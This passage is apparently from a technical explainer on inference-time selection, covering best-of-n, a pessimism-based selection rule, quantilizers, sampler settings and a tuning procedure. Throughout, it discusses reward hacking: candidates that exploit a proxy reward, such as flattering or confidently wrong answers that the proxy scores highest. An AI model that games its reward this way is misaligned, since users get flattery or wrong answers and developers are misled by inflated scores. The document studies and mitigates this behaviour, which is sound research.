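1. Draw N responses and compute their proxy rewards.
2. Find a cutoff λ such that the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over the pool is 1.
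3. Use max(0, (r − λ)/β) as each response's weight. Responses below the cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.
4. Go through a set of responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose five responses have proxy rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.47, and the top three responses have chances of being selected of 53%, 33% and 13%. With β = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.775, and the top two have chances of 90% and 10%.

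This procedure approximates a distribution in which a response can be at most about R/β times as likely as it was under the sampler, where R is the highest possible reward. If R = 1 and β = 0.05, a hack with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the sampler can reach only about 1 in 500, however many candidates the system draws. If that hack had the highest score, best-of-n would return it 63% of the time from a pool of 10,000. No temperature or top-k setting can provide such a limit while still favouring high rewards.

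Leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss compared with a better method is at most:

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

C is again the coverage coefficient, and ε² is the proxy's average squared error. The bound does not contain N, so the guarantee does not get worse as the pool grows. For C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the best β is about 0.0003 and the bound is about 0.009, compared with 0.042 for best-of-n at N = 1,000. But the guarantee holds only if N is at least R/β times a constant and a logarithmic factor, which here means well over 3,000 candidates.

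The table compares the two rules using Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidates. Each cell gives the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-n. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9% / −5.6% | −0.7% / −5.6% | +3.4% / +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | +5.6% / +4.1% | +14.3% / +7.6% | +18.4% / +15.4% |
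| Llama-RM | +12.0% / +12.1% | +24.5% / +25.4% | +41.5% / +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | +12.4% / +13.1% | +21.1% / +16.2% | +26.7% / +21.7% |

InferenceTimePessimism helped most clearly on GSM8K with OASST, where it prevented the loss. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error (about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tests). The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but did not tune the pool size for best-of-n.

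### Quantilizers and the distribution they trust

Limiting selection by reference to a trusted distribution is an older idea than these methods. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for software agents in general. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

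Taylor's solution is the quantilizer. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as a system that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and returns a random one from the top fraction q, rather than the one with the highest score. For example, a system could draw 100 responses from a language model and return one of the ten best at random, which makes q 10%.

This rule makes any response at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, regardless of the kind of harm or how wrong the score is. If the base distribution leads to a disaster once in 10,000 draws, a 10% quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000.

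Best-of-10 has the same limit on harm as the quantilizer, but its winner has an average proxy rank of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer. For a given limit on harm, the quantilizer gets more proxy reward. According to *explained simply quantilizers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Taylor's theorem on optimality applies when people can specify a safe policy but know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

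The guarantee is weak if the base distribution often produces bad responses. If half of a model's responses flatter the user and the proxy scores them highest, everything in the top 10% is flattery. The guarantee limits flattery to ten times its base rate, which has no effect when that rate is 50%. *when to use quantilization* states the underlying assumption that people may leave some failures out of a reward function but should not often make those mistakes themselves. This is plausible for careful people's actions but less so for a language model's output.

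Decoding settings matter here because they change the distribution being ranked. Suppose people checked a model's output at T = 1 without truncation and found one disaster in 10,000 responses. If the system then samples at T = 2, that check no longer applies. If it instead keeps T = 1 but sets top-p to 0.95, a 100-token response can become up to 169 times as likely before selection. A 10% quantilizer could then raise the disaster rate to about 17% in the worst case. Truncation might instead remove the disaster, but we can't base a guarantee on that.

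### A joint tuning procedure

These results suggest tuning the sampler and the selection rule together, on prompts where true reward can be measured:

1. Collect a few hundred typical prompts with exact answers, strict tests or human ratings, and set half of them aside.
2. List the samplers to compare, for example temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, each with no truncation, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05. Record whether the software applies temperature before truncation.
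3. Draw one large pool, such as 128 responses, for each prompt and sampler, and compute the proxy and true reward of every response.
4. Calculate the average proxy and true reward of the chosen response for each sampler, pool size and selection rule.
5. Choose the combination with the highest true reward, and measure it again on the prompts set aside.

Step 4 needs no new responses. If a pool of N is sorted from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, the response in position i wins a random subset of n with probability:

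[number of ways to choose n − 1 from i − 1] / [number of ways to choose n from N]

Weighting the true rewards by these probabilities estimates the true reward of best-of-n for every n up to N. The estimates become unreliable as n approaches N, because they then depend on a single winner per prompt. Minimum Bayes risk decoding and the similarity bonus require recomputing the scores for each subset.

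With 12 samplers and 200 prompts, the procedure requires about 307,000 responses. Automatic checks can handle that many, but human raters could rate only the winners. Freitag and colleagues reduced the work by using BLEURT to choose six samplers for human rating. However, this would have excluded any sampler that produced good translations but scored low on BLEURT.

The second measurement in step 5 is necessary because picking the best of many combinations has its own winner's curse. With 100 prompts and an accuracy of 80%, each measurement has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring of 60 equally good combinations would score about 9 points above its true accuracy. The actual excess is smaller because every combination uses the same prompts, so the errors are partly shared.

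Reward hacking shows up in step 4 as proxy reward rising while true reward falls. It can happen when n grows with one sampler or when the sampler changes at the same n, as when Freitag and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 2. Reading the selected candidates whose proxy reward is too high helps in choosing a remedy. If they are incoherent or depend on odd tokens, a lower temperature or stricter truncation may remove them. If they are confident, fluent and wrong, softer selection or a better proxy is more likely to help.

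### Why proxy reward cannot choose the settings

Proxy reward is much easier to measure than true reward, but choosing the setting with the highest proxy reward favours settings where the proxy overestimates the selected candidate's true reward. The candidate's proxy reward is its true reward plus the proxy's error, so a setting can raise it by raising either part.

The earlier example, in which a small share of responses can exploit the proxy, shows how large the effect can be. In both settings below, 10% of responses are correct and the system picks the one with the highest proxy score out of 100. The proxy gives 1 point to a correct response, 2 points to one that exploits it and 0 to the rest.

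| Share of responses that fool the proxy | Average proxy reward | Correct response returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.10 | 90% |
| 1% | 1.63 | 37% |

A developer who saw only the middle column would choose the second setting. Adding prompts would not help, because its proxy reward really is higher.

The same problem affects pool size n and selection strength b. Expected proxy reward never falls as either increases, so tuning either on proxy reward always leads to the largest value tried.
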